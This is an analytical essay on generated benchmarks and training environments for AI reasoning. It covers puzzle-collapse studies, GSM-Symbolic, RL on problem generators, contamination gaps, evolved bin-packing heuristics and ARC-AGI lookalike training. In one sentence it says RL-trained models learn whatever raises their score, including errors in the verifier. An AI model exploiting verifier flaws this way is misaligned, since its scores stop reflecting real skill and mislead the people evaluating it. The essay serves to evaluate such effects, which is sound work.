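A simulator checked every move in each proposed solution. For each puzzle and size, Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model, allowing up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) each. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues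 concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, the boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs, and six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that size. A model that worked this out and said so would have scored zero. Lawsen implies that models did this but gives no examples.

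The simulator worked correctly. It rejects illegal moves, and any attempt at an impossible puzzle must either include one or stop before everyone has crossed. But the benchmark lacked a check that each generated puzzle could be solved. With six pairs, 12 people and a boat are each on one of two banks, which gives at most 2^13 = 8,192 positions, and an ordinary program can search them all in moments. Alternatively, a larger boat would have made the puzzles solvable. If it holds four, two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over, with every actor always beside their own agent. For GSM-Symbolic, the group had reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models answered correctly, and the same rule would have caught the impossible crossings.

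This error invalidates the results for River Crossing with six or more pairs. It can't explain the collapse in the other three puzzles, where Lawsen's objections are weaker. He argues that the Tower of Hanoi measures how long an answer a model will write. At about ten tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. But most models failed before they reached nine disks, for which the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the maximum number of disks much lower because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step, and commenters corrected this. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early, and cites one output in which a model writes that it is stopping to keep the answer short.

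He also asked four models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but writing the program is much easier than carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake, because the program is a standard textbook exercise and is the same for 15 disks as for three.

Part of the collapse may come from how the generator sets difficulty. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, whatever the number of disks, and never corrects an error. Its chance of solving the puzzle with n disks is 0.999 raised to the power 2^n − 1, which is 97% for five disks, 77% for eight, 36% for ten and 2% for 12. The score collapses even though accuracy on each move stays the same. Lawsen makes the related point that Blocks World needs far fewer moves but much harder decisions.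 The number of disks or blocks therefore doesn't measure the same kind of difficulty in different puzzles. This doesn't explain the shorter chains of thought, unless the models were giving up on long answers.

The results still show that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions, even to a puzzle whose method they knew. This limitation is narrower than the one Shojaee and colleagues claimed.

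### Scores close to the maximum

By 2026, strong models scored close to the maximum on GSM-Symbolic. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, which ran 1,000 of the benchmark's questions in March 2026, treats it as saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish good models from one another. Models still have some room to improve on other generated tests, such as JustLogic, where GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%.

Scores on generated variants predict scores on human-written problems of the same kind. Across the 20 models that Długosz and colleagues tested, scores on the variants and on the original problems correlate at 0.98. This is about the most favourable case possible, because the templates came from those same original problems and the models range from very weak to fairly strong.

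The same scores provide very little information about models near the top. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than o1-preview on the variants (94.9% against 92.7%), but o1-preview was ahead by 6 points when the problems had two more clauses and by 14 when they had an irrelevant clause. If a near-perfect score fails to predict which of two models will do better on a slightly altered template, it can hardly predict which will do better on competition problems. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* takes saturation as evidence that models handle elementary arithmetic robustly, but says this does not show they can do advanced mathematics.

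Human-written problems are an imperfect standard too. Shojaee and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 edition, but the models did worse, possibly because the 2024 problems had entered their training data. A fair test of whether scores on generated problems predict scores on human-written ones would need new human-written problems each time.

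A model may also score higher because it is familiar with a type of problem, even if it has memorised none of the test items. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish a model that has seen the test questions from one that has seen many training questions of the same type. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason to solve a fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like muscle memory. They offer this as an intuition and don't measure it. Changing the numbers in a template doesn't remove this kind of familiarity.

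## What happens when systems are trained or searched for against the generator itself?

Systems trained or selected by their scores on generated problems usually get better at problems from the same generator. Whether they get better at anything else seems to depend largely on how varied the training problems are.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model is trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The generator supplies a problem, the model writes several answers, and the verifier scores each one. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The model learns whatever raises its score, which can include exploiting statistical features of the problems and errors in the verifier, as well as the intended skill. A generator can keep producing new problems, so it can be used for both testing and training.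 Stojanovski and colleagues offer their library for both purposes, and one of its generators produces GSM-Symbolic problems.

### Transfer between categories

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy on the new task rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% in algorithms and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. It also rose from 40.3% to 42.3% in cognition (mostly pattern puzzles) and from 0% to 3.3% in games.

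The last two gains are too small to mean much. Each test had 50 problems, so 3.3% is fewer than two problems, and a score near 40% has a standard error of about 7 points. Stojanovski and colleagues ran each experiment three times, but always on the same 50 problems, so the repeats don't reduce the error from the choice of problems. They take the result in games as a sign that training can create entirely new abilities, but two puzzles are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

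They then trained separate models on four categories and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a dash where they reported no result.

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
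| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Thirteen of the 16 scores went up. Stojanovski and colleagues call this strong evidence that the training develops transferable reasoning, and suggest explanations such as games teaching a model to satisfy constraints, which helps in algebra. But the model trained on games stopped improving at games early on and still gained 21.8 points in algebra, so something other than skill at games probably carried over. It may have been the ability to format answers correctly, which the training rewarded separately. The table reports only correctness, but a verifier may reject a right answer that it can't parse, so a model that has learned to format its answers properly would score higher in every category.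 Training a model on the formatting reward alone would show how much of the gain this explains.

The results on outside benchmarks raise the same doubt. After training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry, the Qwen model went from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K and from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH. A Llama model of about the same size gained 0.5 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 1.2 points, so only Qwen's 9.7-point gain on MATH is clear.

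*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind JustLogic) reports a MATH score of 62.2% for the same Qwen model before any training, higher than the model's score after training in the other study. The MATH scores in the paper's reinforcement learning experiments are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that those experiments used 500 of the 5,000 problems. The two studies may also have prompted the model or read its answers differently. Training on MATH's own training problems raised the score by only 2.0 points, compared with 9.7 points from generated exercises in the other study. Generated exercises seem unlikely to teach nearly five times as much competition mathematics as competition problems do, so a good part of the 9.7 points may come from the model learning to answer in the way that study's test setup requires.

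### Harder problems, combined skills and new approaches

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined more closely how far a skill transfers. They wrote 40 templates in six areas of mathematics and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 generated problems. They tested each trained model on new problems of the same kind and on problems that differed from the training set in a planned way.

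When the new problems differed only in being harder, much of the skill carried over. In logic grid puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who owns what, the untrained model scored about 30%. Training on the two easiest levels added 61 points on those levels and 53 on harder puzzles. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. But the benefit disappeared at higher levels. On problems about greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised the score on level 3 from 6% to 10%, while training on levels 1 to 4 left the score on level 5 unchanged at 3%.

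Combining skills was harder. Sun and colleagues trained the model on two skills separately, then tested it on problems that need both. For example, they trained it on divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, then tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model often became good at the separate skills, gaining nearly 70 points on a task about rotating polygons. But training on divisors and roots brought no gain on the combined problem, and most other combinations gained only a few points. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing one of the skills with a similar one cut those gains substantially.

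The last set of problems looks like the training set but calls for another approach. A training problem might ask how many different five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The solver can go through the cases with one, two or three c's and add up the arrangements. A test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases gets longer as n grows, but there is a short way. With unlimited copies there would be 3^n words, and only three of them use the same letter n times, so the answer is

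3^n − 3,

which is 240 for n = 5. On problems of this sort, the trained models mostly scored near zero. One kind gained 10 points, but when Sun and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model was still using the familiar method, which happened to work on some easy variants.

In one case, training a model on ordinary problems about the rank of a matrix raised its score on such problems by 56 points but lowered its score on unusual rank problems by 30. Before training, the model had solved about 70% of the unusual problems.

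Sun and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning overfits to patterns within each kind of problem. The matrix result fits this explanation well, but the gains on harder grid puzzles fit it less well, since a model that had learned only the surface features of easy puzzles should not have improved so much on hard ones. The model seems to have learned a method that works across the template, then applied it where another method was needed. The training runs were also short and used narrow sets of problems, so they did not reward switching methods when needed.

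### Hundreds of generators

*RLVE* (2026) built 400 generators by hand and trained models on all of them together. The problems came from programming competitions, puzzles, calculus and other sources, and the models had to solve them without running code.

With so many generators, difficulty becomes a practical problem. A problem teaches the model nothing when all its answers get the same reward, because none of them is above average. If the model answers correctly with probability p and writes eight answers, the chance that they include both right and wrong ones is

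1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

This is 99% when p is one half, but only 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. A generator with a fixed difficulty is therefore useful only while the model's p is between these extremes. In an experiment with sorting and multiplication, a fixed range of very easy problems eventually stopped producing useful ones, and a very wide range produced few to begin with.

*RLVE* starts each generator at its easiest level and adds the next level whenever the model gets at least 90% of answers right at the current top level. As the top level rises, the lowest ones are dropped. The generator's sampling rule therefore depends on the model, which always practises near the limit of its ability. After 400 training steps on 256 generators, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12, so no single setting would have suited all of them. Stojanovski and colleagues also found that adapting the difficulty helped,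 in a small experiment on spelling words backwards. A model that began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones as it improved learned faster, and ended up better, than one that saw all lengths from the start.

*RLVE* trained each of four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 generators and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other generators. All four models did better with each larger set. A single generator can supply as many problems as needed, so the improvement must come from the variety. This result agrees with the robot experiment of Jestel and colleagues, where the most varied maps produced the most general skill. However, the same team wrote the training and test generators, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity with that team's way of setting problems.

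The outside benchmarks are a better test. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. Training it on all 400 generators raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. More training on the original problems raised the average by only 0.49 points, even though it used more than three times as much computing power. One of the six benchmarks takes its problems from OMEGA, which also generates them from templates, but others contain human-written competition mathematics and programming problems.

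This comparison favours the generators, since the model had already got what it could from the other data and any fresh set of good problems might have helped. A second, fairer experiment started from a model without this kind of training and compared the 400 generators with DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 hard mathematics problems. After the same number of steps, the model trained on the generators scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on programming, general logic and most of the mathematics, and about equally well on the AIME competition. The generators contained no material written for any of these benchmarks, so this is good evidence of real transfer, though only for a small model and a gain of a few points. The researchers also call their approach far cheaper, because DeepMath-103K required about $138,000 and 127,000 hours of computing to build, but that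 leaves out the work of writing 400 generators, which they describe as substantial.

They tried having language models write the questions, generators and verifiers, but gave up because the questions were ambiguous, the generators were slow or produced invalid or repetitive problems, and the verifiers couldn't handle the variety of answers.

### Training on the test itself

Chen and colleagues asked how much a model would gain by cheating. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, using reinforcement learning both times, and gave both copies the test. The *Oracle Performance Gap* (OPG) is the difference as a share of the cheating model's score:

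OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test,

where P_test is the test score of the copy trained on the test problems, and P_train that of the copy trained on the training problems. The benchmarks were MATH, GSM8K, a collection of competition problems called DeepScaler, and HeadQA, which comes from Spanish medical exams. All values in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Untrained | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | OPG |
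|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3 billion | 62.2 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 0.3 |
| MATH | 7 billion | 68.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K | 3 billion | 83.0 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | 7 billion | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepScaler | 3 billion | 33.4 | 35.1 | 34.9 | −0.8 |
| DeepScaler | 7 billion | 35.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 | −5.1 |
| HeadQA | 3 billion | 55.0 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 0.9 |
| HeadQA | 7 billion | 52.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 0.7 |

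Cheating made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping the test problems unseen no longer ensures that a benchmark measures generalisation. If an honest developer and a cheat both get 64%, an evaluator can't tell from the score which of them trained the model, or whether the model has learned mathematics or only this benchmark's kind of mathematics.

When a model trained on the test seeds scores about the same as an honest model, the split can't show whether the honest model has learned the general skill or only the generator. Someone who can add gains nothing from seeing the sums beforehand, so a fully general skill would give the same result. A generator leads to this situation by design, because its training and test instances come from the same distribution. Once a model has practised on enough instances, training on the test seeds adds little in either case.

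The gap may also be small because the reward only reflects whether an answer was right, so this kind of training may be poor at storing answers even when the developer wants it to. The gap also can't be large where training adds little, and on MATH the smaller model's cheating copy gained only 2.2 points in total. A more informative measure is the difference between the two trained copies divided by the cheating copy's total gain. On HeadQA this is about 4% for the smaller model and 2% for the larger one, so nearly all of a big improvement came without seeing the test. On GSM8K it is 23% and 20%, so the difference is small in points but not negligible as a share of the gain.

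Chen and colleagues contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given answers. With fine-tuning, the gaps on MATH were 22% and 35%. These figures are a poor guide to the gap a healthy benchmark should show, partly because fine-tuning badly damaged the models. The smaller one scored 40.0% after training on the test problems themselves, compared with 62.2% without any training. Also, the copy trained on the training problems learned from worked solutions, but Chen and colleagues mention none for the copy trained on the test.

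Their other tests used problems less like the model's training data. In the first, they sorted about 45,000 mathematics problems by meaning, trained a model on 2,000 very similar ones, and tested it at five increasing distances from that group. The gains over the untrained model were 17.5, 0.75, 0, −1.25 and −2.5 points. They describe the negative values as an inversion, in which training becomes harmful. Each test had only 80 problems, so the 17.5-point gain is a difference of 14 problems and the 2.5-point loss is a difference of two. The evidence that the gain disappears is therefore much stronger than the evidence that training does harm.

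They also used a language model to sort the MATH training problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a model on each level. The averages over all levels were nearly the same, between 78.6% and 80.1% for the larger model. On the hardest level, the model trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the model trained on the easiest level scored 52.0%, the same as without training. An average can hide such a difference. Part of the difference must come from familiarity, though, because the model trained on the hardest level had already trained on the problems used to test it.

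Chen and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems generalises better, because the model trained on the hardest level averaged 84.1% on the other four levels, while the one trained on the easiest level averaged 74.0%. But each average excludes the level the model was trained on, so the first model was tested on four easier levels and the second on four harder ones. The untrained model scores 83.4% and 72.5% on the same levels, so the gains from training are 0.8 and 1.5 points, and the advantage of hard problems disappears. In a supplementary experiment that compared all the models on one balanced test, those trained on hard problems did score higher, but the researchers had chosen each model's best version by its score on that same test.

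Finally, Chen and colleagues rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held, for example by changing the order in which one does additions and multiplications. The trained models' scores fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one of their examples, the model ignored the new rule and used the usual one. They don't report how the untrained models did, so the models may well have had this habit before the training.

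### Programs evolved against a score

Developers can also search for a program that scores well without changing the language model. In FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model writes versions of a short program, an evaluator scores each one on a set of problems, and the best versions go back into the prompt as examples for the next round. Only the score guides the search. This is closer to automated research than the training experiments are, because the system generates ideas, tests them and builds on the ones that score best.

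In *online bin packing*, a popular test case, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. A simple rule called Best-Fit, known since at least the 1970s, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Evolved programs have beaten Best-Fit, but on narrow tests. The search in *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* (2024) scored its candidates on five generated instances, each with 5,000 items and bins of capacity 100. The item sizes all came from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the sizes found in many real scheduling problems.

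In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five evolved programs with five hand-designed rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They measured how many more bins each one used than the minimum possible given the total size of the items. On Weibull instances with 10,000 items, a FunSearch program they call FSW used 0.37% more bins than this minimum, and Best-Fit used 4.00% more. Across the 12 datasets, FSW used 113% more and Best-Fit used 5.85% more. FSW came last on every dataset, including one with the same bin capacity and item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

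The program's formula shows one way in which a search can fit its generator. For an item of size s and a bin with room b and capacity C, FSW begins with the score

(b − C)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

With C = 100, s = 20 and b = 50, the three terms are 125, 6.25 and 0.31. Recording the same sizes in units a hundred times smaller doesn't change the packing problem, but it changes the terms to 12,500, 6.25 and 0.003, so the program gives them different weights. This fault can't show up in a search where every bin has a capacity of 100. It doesn't fully explain FSW's poor results, though, because FSW also did badly with bins of that size.

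Sim and colleagues tried to repair the programs by tuning their numerical constants, but this changed the results by at most 2.5% over the whole collection. They suggest that the programs are too specialised for tuning to help.

One evolved program, FS1, did transfer well to other kinds of instance. It came second overall, just behind Best-Fit, and clearly beat Best-Fit on the kind of instance FS1 had evolved on. FS1 gives the highest scores to bins that the item would fill almost exactly, and otherwise favors bins that would keep plenty of room. Its thresholds only go up to about 20 units, so when bins hold thousands of units, nearly all of them get the same score. The program then probably acts like First-Fit, another hand-designed rule, which takes the first bin with enough room and works well on many kinds of instance. If this reading of the code is right, FS1 transfers partly because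 its special rules rarely apply to other kinds of instance.

Sim and colleagues also ran into the problem with their own instances. For each of nine rules, they generated 100 new instances on which that rule beat all the others. On instances won by another rule, the FunSearch program FS2 came within 1% of the winner 28% of the time and Best-Fit 12% of the time, which made FS2 look like the better all-round choice. On the 12 independent datasets, the figures were 27% for FS2 and 40% for Best-Fit. The item sizes in the new instances all came from the distribution on which FS2 had evolved.

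A warehouse whose parcels follow that Weibull distribution would still save a good deal by using FSW, and Whiteson and colleagues would call this fitting, not overfitting. The warehouse would have to check that its parcels follow the distribution before adopting FSW, and keep checking afterward, because a change in the parcels could make FSW far worse than the rule it replaced.

Not all later studies have taken up the point. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) claims that its evolved program is robust across varied problems, and bases this on Weibull instances with different capacities and numbers of items, five for each setting. *X-evolve* (2025) describes a more careful procedure, with one set of instances for the search, another for choosing the best program and a third for the final test. The separate test set prevents lucky selection from inflating the chosen program's score, but if all three sets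 come from the same generator, the score can still reflect skill specific to that generator. Testing on other distributions would take little extra work, since Sim and colleagues have published the instances they used.

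## Can developers fit a hidden test by generating lookalike tasks?

Keeping test items secret doesn't stop developers from fitting them if the secret items resemble public ones. A developer can generate millions of tasks in the style of the public examples and train on those. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, believes this has happened to the first two versions, although the evidence it has published is thin. Chollet, who created the tests, had people make most of the original puzzles by hand so that developers could not prepare for them.

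### The argument against a master program

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own unstated rule, which turns the first grid in every pair into the second. One puzzle's rule, for example, is to draw a green border around each pink rectangle and fill its holes with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

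In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that if one fixed "master" program generated all the tasks, a developer could solve them all by reverse-engineering it. He presumed the program would be simple, since a person had to write it. He wanted to measure *developer-aware generalisation*, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. By this standard, new CoinRun levels are a weak test because developers know the generator. Chollet classed them as a test of *local generalisation*, the ability to handle new points from a known distribution after seeing many examples from it.

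His argument assumes that anyone who has the program can solve its tasks, which is often true. The cooking template contains the formula for its answer, and SimpleLogic's Rule-Priority sampler finds its answers by forward chaining, so a developer who copies either generator also gets a solver.

It isn't true of every generator, though. Suppose a program multiplies two random prime numbers of about 308 digits each and asks for the two factors. The program fits on a page, and anyone can check an answer with one multiplication. But even with the full source code, a developer has no publicly known way to factor the product in a practical time on today's computers. Generating the question is easy because the program starts with the primes, while the solver has to recover them from their product.

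The developer might still find the hidden test by trying every possible seed, unless the seed is long and secret. With a 32-bit seed, the generator can produce only about 4.3 billion different tests. Using 1,000 processor cores that each try ten seeds a second, a developer could run through all of them in five days and look for the one that gives the right product.

Factoring is therefore a counterexample to the claim that reverse-engineering a simple generator is always enough. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's wider case, because a known generator lets developers work on the problem in advance, even when the problem is hard. If somebody discovered a fast way to factor, a system that used it would get a perfect score, but the discoverer would have done the thinking, and the score would not measure how the system deals with an unfamiliar problem.

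Chollet also thought that a static program limits how varied and complex the tasks can be. Again, this is not strictly true, since a short program can generate random computer programs and set the task of predicting their output. Most of these tasks would be meaningless to a person, like the "Frankenstein" problems that worried Hernández-Orallo. The limit applies to variety that is useful in a test. Chollet suggested instead generating tasks with a "teacher" program that keeps learning, adapts its tasks to the system under test and draws new material from an outside source such as the real world.

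### Hand-made puzzles and generated copies

Chollet warned in 2019 that his 1,000 hand-made puzzles might overlap in their ideas and so allow shortcuts. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 entries together solved 49%. So fairly simple searches solved about half of the hidden puzzles, although no developer had seen them.

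The original GPT-3 language model scored 0% on the public evaluation puzzles. In 2024, the winning team reached 53.5% on the hidden puzzles with *test-time training*, in which a model trains briefly on the examples in each test puzzle before answering it. Chollet and colleagues say this method relies heavily on additional ARC-like data. Competitors could use a collection of 400,000 generated tasks, or Re-ARC, a program that produces unlimited new examples of the 400 public training puzzles.

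The organisers compared scores on public and hidden puzzles to detect overfitting, and treated a gap of more than 10 points as a warning. One entry scored 62.8% on the public evaluation puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, which the organisers keep unpublished but use to test models over the internet. This check can reveal that a system has memorised public puzzles, but it can't detect training on lookalikes, because practising the style that both sets share will improve a system's scores on both.

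The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could fit a hidden test by generating lookalike tasks on a large scale. A language model writes new tasks that imitate the public ones, so nobody has to see a hidden task. The model then tries to solve the new tasks, and a program checks its solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and the improved model writes and solves more tasks. This is close to training with verifiable rewards, except that the model also generates the tasks.

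Millions of generated tasks might be enough to cover the combinations of ideas in a hidden test. Suppose each hidden puzzle combined two of 60 basic ideas, such as symmetry, counting or falling objects. A million generated puzzles spread evenly over the 1,770 possible pairs would include about 565 examples of each. A hidden puzzle would have a new layout but hardly ever a new combination. With four ideas per puzzle, there would be 487,635 combinations, and a million puzzles would include only about two examples of each. More complex puzzles are harder to cover in advance, especially since Sun and colleagues found that models trained on separate skills mostly failed to combine them. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, required more reasoning steps per puzzle but kept the same grids and format.

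### What Gemini wrote

The foundation's published evidence that this has happened is two sentences that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote while solving a puzzle: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI's files store colours as digits, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, but the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours. Even if the model had known the ten possible colours, a random guess would have had only a 1 in 90 chance of matching both digits.

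This is good evidence that Gemini's training data contained material about ARC-AGI. It is much weaker evidence of training on generated lookalikes, because the colour code is public and a model could have learned it from the original puzzles or from people discussing them. It also doesn't show that the familiarity raised the score. Researchers could test that directly by shuffling the digits, or replacing them with letters, and seeing whether the model solves fewer of the same hidden puzzles.

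Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) assert in *ARC Prize 2025* that the new kind of overfitting is occurring, but say they cannot determine whether it is accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helps. Intent matters less for interpreting the scores than for judging the companies, because a model that had absorbed thousands of similar puzzles by accident would have the same advantage as one whose developers had generated them on purpose. Training on the public puzzles was also allowed, since the foundation publishes them partly to teach systems the basic concepts.

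### NVARC and ARC-GEN

The clearest case of deliberate training on generated puzzles comes from an open competition that allowed it. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It applied the 2024 winners' method of test-time training to a 4-billion-parameter model and made heavy use of synthetic data. The 2024 winners came second with 16.53%, using a redesigned system.

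The two systems differed in other ways, so the 7.5-point gap can't be attributed to the synthetic data alone. CompressARC, a program that starts from random weights and trains on one puzzle at a time with no other data, gives some idea of what is possible without lookalike tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers knew what ARC-AGI puzzles look like, so even this score is not a pure measure of developer-aware generalisation.

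Commercial models scored higher than NVARC's system, but at a higher price. NVARC's system cost $0.20 per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. A program that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers raised that model's score from 31% to 54%, at about $31 per puzzle. Outsiders can't tell how many grid puzzles were in these models' training data.

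Some generators make new examples of known puzzles instead of new puzzles. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) provides one for each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The generator for the pink-rectangle puzzle picks the rectangles' positions, sizes and holes at random, tries again if they overlap, and then draws both grids. Moffitt notes that writing a generator was usually much easier than writing a solution, because the programmer can see the finished output and hide parts of it to make the input. Factoring is similar, since multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product.

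Moffitt also worried about gaps in coverage. If a generator drew only solid rectangles, a program that ignores holes would pass. He therefore checked that each generator, given the right settings, could reproduce every original example of its puzzle. This shows that the generator can produce such cases, but not that it does so often.

Re-ARC, by contrast, is designed to vary features that the original examples keep constant, such as the size of the grid and the number of rectangles. Moffitt ran the solution programs from BARC, another collection of ARC-AGI generators, on both Re-ARC's and ARC-GEN's examples. Their success rate was 3.7% on Re-ARC's examples and 100% on ARC-GEN's, which stay close to the originals. A program can evidently solve a puzzle in its original form but fail when more of the puzzle's features vary.

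ARC-GEN's main use so far has been to prevent overfitting. In a Google contest for the shortest program that solves each puzzle, competitors could have stored the handful of known answers in compressed form. The organisers ran every entry on hundreds of generated examples per puzzle, so storing the answers would have made a program far too long to win. But ARC-GEN is limited as training data for the hidden test because it covers 400 known rules and the hidden puzzles use others. Developers who want lookalikes of hidden puzzles have to generate new rules as well.

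### Hidden games that differ from the public ones

The foundation concluded that a hidden test must differ from anything the public has seen. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models over the internet, and the foundation reserves the other half for its competition.

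According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the hidden games are harder than the public ones, use a wider range of mechanics and have little overlap with them. When ARC Prize announced a prize in its 2026 competition, it wrote that the games can't be memorised because of the hidden set. This is true of individual games, but it was also true of the hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Any protection against lookalike tasks has to come from the difference between the public and hidden games, and ARC Prize gives no measure of that difference.

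It does have a test for whether two games are too similar. Let A and B be the lengths of two programs that each solve one game, and J the length of a single program that solves both. The designers considered the games insufficiently distinct if the joint program was at least 50% shorter than the two separate ones put together, that is, if

J ≤ (A + B) / 2.

The idea is that a joint program can be short only if the games share most of their logic. But the threshold is very lenient. Suppose the shortest solutions to two games have 200 and 300 lines. The test would flag the pair only if 250 lines could solve both, which is impossible because the second game alone needs 300. In general, the joint program's length J can't be smaller than the larger of the individual lengths A and B, which is never below their average. With the shortest possible solutions, the test therefore flags a pair only when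 A, B and J are all equal. Solutions that people write in practice are somewhat longer than necessary, so the test may flag more pairs than this, but passing it is weak evidence that two games are different.

It also compares only two games at a time. Suppose each of the 135 games needs a 200-line solution, and 100 of those lines are the same for every game. Any two games then need 300 lines together instead of 400, which is 25% fewer, so every pair passes. But a library for all 135 games would need 13,600 lines instead of 27,000, so a developer could prepare about half of the work in advance. The games probably have a fair amount in common, because one studio made them all with the same engine, the same few controls and the same design rules, such as an easy first level that introduces the game. For a developer who wants to imitate the games, the studio works much like a generator, even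 though people made them.

The foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting to ARC-AGI-3. A system can easily overfit to particular public games; the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. A system can also overfit to the whole type of game, through training on many generated lookalikes or built-in strategies. To discourage both, the official leaderboard leaves out public games and accepts only general-purpose models that nobody has prepared for the test. The foundation can control the software it runs around a model, but it has no comparable control over what a company used to train the model.

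### The harness experiment

A *harness* is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it remembers between moves and which tools it can use. The foundation had researchers build harnesses for three of the public games, and later tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which lets the model write Python code to search and reorganise the record of its earlier moves. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without that harness.

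*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over from seen to unseen games, but the two examples don't really show this. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was one of the three target games, so the 97.1% looks like a success on a new game. The examples show that the harness helped greatly with one new game and not at all with another. To support its stronger claim, the foundation would need to publish average scores for the target games and for all the others.

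The TR87 result still matters because it shows that neither the format nor the controls caused the low scores. The model could read the grid and send moves well enough to play almost perfectly.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on both how many levels a system finishes and how many moves it makes. The system gets (h/a)² for each level it finishes, where a is the number of moves it makes and h is the number made by people with a good but not exceptional result. The score for a level is capped slightly above the human standard. A system that finished every level with twice as many moves as those people would score 25%. Later levels count more than early ones.

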